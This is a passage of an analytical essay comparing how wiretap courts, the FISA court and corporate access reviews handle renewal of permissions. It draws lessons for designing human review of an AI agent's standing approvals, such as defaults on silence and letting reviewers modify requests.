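Judges almost never refuse a first wiretap request. The U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519* lists 30,694 requests and 30,686 authorizations from 2005 to 2015, a difference of eight, or about 1 in 3,800. The courts do not publish a similar figure for extensions. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts only the 1,242 extensions that investigators requested and judges authorized.

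Even so, many wiretaps end at the first or second deadline. According to the 2025 report, judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps and granted 1,242 extensions, for a total of 2,977 periods of permission, nearly all about 30 days long. Only 42% of those periods were extended. Judges rarely refuse first requests, so most of the other 58% probably ended because investigators did not ask for more time.

Investigators may not ask for an extension because they have made their arrests or the suspect has changed phones. Listening is also expensive, at very roughly $2,000 a day, given that the average wiretap with reported costs came to $92,963 and the average wiretap ran for 47 days. Writing an extension request takes work as well. But investigators would have stopped some of these wiretaps without any deadline, so the 58% doesn't measure how many the deadline ended.

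The deadline also does not prevent long investigations. In a drugs case in the Central District of California, a judge extended one order ten times, for a total of 330 days, or eleven full periods. Another order, in Queens, New York, also had ten extensions and ran for 327 days. Both may have been justified, since a large drug ring can take a year to investigate. The published figures do not show whether the tenth request was examined more closely than the first.

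### Does the intelligence court rubber-stamp?

A separate court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, handles requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. Critics have long called it a rubber stamp because it approves nearly every request. The government replies that weak requests never reach a final decision, because officials change or withdraw them after hearing the judges' concerns.

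Official figures for 2025 support both descriptions, depending on what one counts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the government requested electronic surveillance in 250 final applications. The court approved surveillance in all of them and modified the proposed orders in eight. But the government must submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and the figures from the courts' own administrators include those drafts and also cover physical searches.

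| What the court did with proposed applications in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |
| Total | 257 | 100% |

By this count, the court changed or refused 39% of what the government first proposed. That includes drafts that officials withdrew after learning the court would not grant them as submitted. The reply to the charge that the court is a rubber stamp is therefore partly right, and anyone who looked only at the final applications would miss most of the court's influence.

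The count of modifications does not show how much each one mattered, since removing a target and adding a reporting requirement would each count as one. It also doesn't separate renewals from first applications. The list of required contents in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* covers applications submitted, granted, modified and denied, but does not mention renewals. Readers therefore couldn't tell from these numbers if judges were examining first applications closely and then approving renewals with little review.

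One well-known case suggests that renewal can fail even with an attentive judge. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general examined the original application and three renewals to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions, ten of them new in the renewals. The court had approved all four applications. Some of the missing facts were in the FBI's own files, and the judges could learn them only from the FBI. A renewal is supposed to include what people have learned since the last decision, but the applicant left out part of it.

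This case also limits the reply about withdrawn applications. Discussion before the final filing can improve a request that looks weak on paper, but it does little about one that looks strong because of what it omits. The reply is also limited for ordinary wiretaps. The courts publish no count of drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether 8 refusals in 30,694 requests reflect careful preparation by prosecutors or easy approval by judges.

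### Managers who re-certify their employees' access

Employees accumulate permissions to use computer systems as they change jobs within a company. Banking, accounting and health regulations therefore push large organizations to hold access reviews, in which a manager or system administrator goes through a list of permissions and decides which to keep. This resembles reviewing an agent's standing approvals, since each item is a permission that somebody once had a reason to grant.

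*Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026) reprints a 2021 study by Groll and colleagues of a quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to check 71,464 permissions, about 84 each. They kept 93.9%, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided for reasons such as illness and technical problems.

A low removal rate could mean that nearly all the permissions were necessary or that reviewers missed many excessive ones. Ten specialists interviewed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, on average, 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. If that were true of this company, about 16,300 of the permissions would have been excessive, and reviewers, who removed 887, would have caught at most 5.4% of them. If only 3% were excessive, reviewers could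 have caught up to 41% of them.

The 22.8% is a guess by people who mostly earn their living by improving access controls, so it may well be too high. But Groll and colleagues also found specific mistakes. They trained a model on each reviewer's choices, then had the other reviewers' models vote on that reviewer's decisions, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. In one large application, the method flagged 33 permissions that a reviewer had kept. Experts at the two companies working on the study agreed that 30 of them were errors. The researchers had set the method to flag only the clearest cases, so 30 is not an estimate of all the errors.

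In one example, two employees had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their permissions for removal. A system administrator responsible for some of their other permissions did not know they had left, and approved those permissions. More attention would not have helped him, because his list apparently did not include that information. In other cases, the experts thought the reviewer had pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

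### Why managers keep permissions

Baumer and colleagues explain why a manager has more to fear from removing a permission than from keeping it. If she removes one that an employee needs, the employee complains within a day or so and everyone knows who made the decision. Keeping an unneeded permission usually has no consequences, and if an intruder uses it two years later, she shares the blame with everyone who approved it before her. A colleague may also resent losing access.

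Requiring a written explanation does not reliably make reviewers think before they approve permissions. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a company that made reviewers write a note for each permission. A reviewer filled every box with question marks, and the software accepted them. Requiring a written reason to renew an AI agent's task could fail in the same way.

The specialists also described managers who see reviews as somebody else's job. Earlier research found that some companies hold reviews every quarter, although the rules require only one a year, because they expect too few people to take part in each one. Quarterly reviews may satisfy an auditor, but they send four times as many lists to managers who don't think reviewing them is their job.

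### Experiments with review screens

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 102 students, most of whom had studied business computing and IT security. Each played the head of a fictional marketing department and reviewed 160 permissions, half of them excessive. A one-page guide described each team's work and gave enough information to decide every case correctly.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One saw no preselected answer, one saw "keep" preselected for every permission, and one saw "remove" preselected for every permission. Students could change any answer. The published averages imply the following results.

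| Preselected answer | Excess permissions removed (of 80) | Needed permissions removed (of 80) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (75%) | 8 (10%) | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 59 (74%) | 7 (9%) | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 64 (80%) | 13 (16%) | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "remove" made the students remove more of everything, including permissions that people needed. It did not make them clearly better at telling needed permissions from unneeded ones, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Preselecting "keep" mostly saved time. Only two of the 102 students seem to have accepted the preselected choices throughout, although the specialists had worried that reviewers would do so.

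The time students spent did not correlate with their accuracy across the whole group, but the six who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than average. Students also had a fair idea of how well they had done. Baumer and colleagues suggest asking real reviewers how confident they are, since a company usually has no list of correct answers to check their decisions against. This seems worth trying, but managers may be less candid with their employer than students are with a researcher.

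A catch rate of about 75% shows that people can find excess permissions when half the list is wrong and the answers are on one sheet of paper. A manager at the European company had neither advantage, and the students did not have to face angry colleagues. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the review software they used, though the results do not favor preselected answers.

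Better displays have had mixed results as well. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) designed a review screen around what a reviewer needs to know, including each user's job and permission history. They compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 people. The new screen made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. The added efficiency is useful to a manager with hundreds of decisions to make, but it may only help her make the same decisions faster.

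Facts that the review software gathers itself probably help a reviewer more than others, because the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the employee's word. According to Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks*, Microsoft's software can show when a person last signed in and recommend removing anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days. It can also point out someone whose access differs from that of colleagues in the same part of the company. But a recent sign-in doesn't prove that a person should have access, and an accountant may need a year-end system only once a year.

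### What silence does in an access review

The administrator who sets up an access review in Microsoft's software chooses what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. Microsoft's *Create access reviews for groups and apps* lists four options: leave the access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow the software's recommendation. Leaving access unchanged and approving it both let the person keep it, but only the second records an approval, even though no reviewer gave one.

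Whether access continues or ends when a reviewer doesn't answer could easily matter more than the reviewers' decisions. In the review that Groll and colleagues studied, reviewers left 3,461 permissions unanswered, almost four times as many as they removed. If no answer had meant removal, the company would have withdrawn all 3,461 without anyone judging them, and most were probably necessary.

Reviewers can also select "Don't know". Microsoft states that the user then keeps her access and the system records the choice. So if an administrator has chosen to remove access when a reviewer doesn't respond, selecting "Don't know" lets the employee keep access she would lose without a reply.

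Microsoft describes a staged review for risky exceptions to a company's rules. Employees first say whether they still need the exception, and those who do not answer lose it. Their managers then review only the employees who said yes, and the system's owners review only those the managers approved. This gives each later reviewer a shorter list and makes employees act to keep their access. An employee may still say yes to access she never uses, since doing so takes almost no effort.

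### What the three settings have in common

| | Catheter stop orders | Surveillance orders | Access reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of refusal | The patient, if she still needs the catheter, and staff who must reinsert it | Investigators; the judge bears little | The employee, then the manager who gets the complaint |
| What the reviewer can check independently | The patient's condition, against a written list | Very little, as the applicant supplies the evidence | Sometimes who has left and who has signed in |
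| What silence does | The catheter comes out | Permission ends | Depends on the administrator's setting |
| How often reviewers refuse | No figure, but unneeded use fell by 1.69 days per patient | Wiretaps: 8 of 30,694 first requests, extensions unknown; intelligence court: 3 of 257 in full | 1.2% of permissions in one company |

Refusal rates are a poor guide to whether a renewal rule changes anything. Wiretap judges refuse almost nobody, yet more than half of the permitted periods are not followed by another. Managers in the access review refused more often than wiretap judges, but probably left most of the excess access in place. A renewal rule can affect whether people request renewal as well as whether they get it, and official refusal counts cover only the requests that were made and turned down.

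The clearest change came where permission ended by default and somebody nearby could check a simple fact. A nurse with a stop order can see whether the patient meets a condition on the list, and can remove the catheter without having to persuade anyone. The manager who knew that two employees had left was in much the same position. The administrator could use the same button but lacked the manager's knowledge, and the judges in the Page case depended on information from the people making the request.

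Letting reviewers modify a request, rather than only approve or reject it, also seems to help. The intelligence court denied 1% of proposed applications outright but modified 32%. A manager who can only keep or remove an employee's access to the payroll system may keep it because removing it would stop the employee's work, even when read-only access would be enough. Similarly, if the bookkeeper can only choose "Renew" or "Cancel" for her Friday agent, she will press "Renew" because she needs her suppliers paid. She might lower the payment limit or drop three old suppliers if she had the option.

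These comparisons are loose because hospitals, courts and companies differ in many other ways, and only the catheter trial assigned the rule at random. Access reviews most closely resemble renewing an agent's permissions, and their reviewers also have the most reason to approve.
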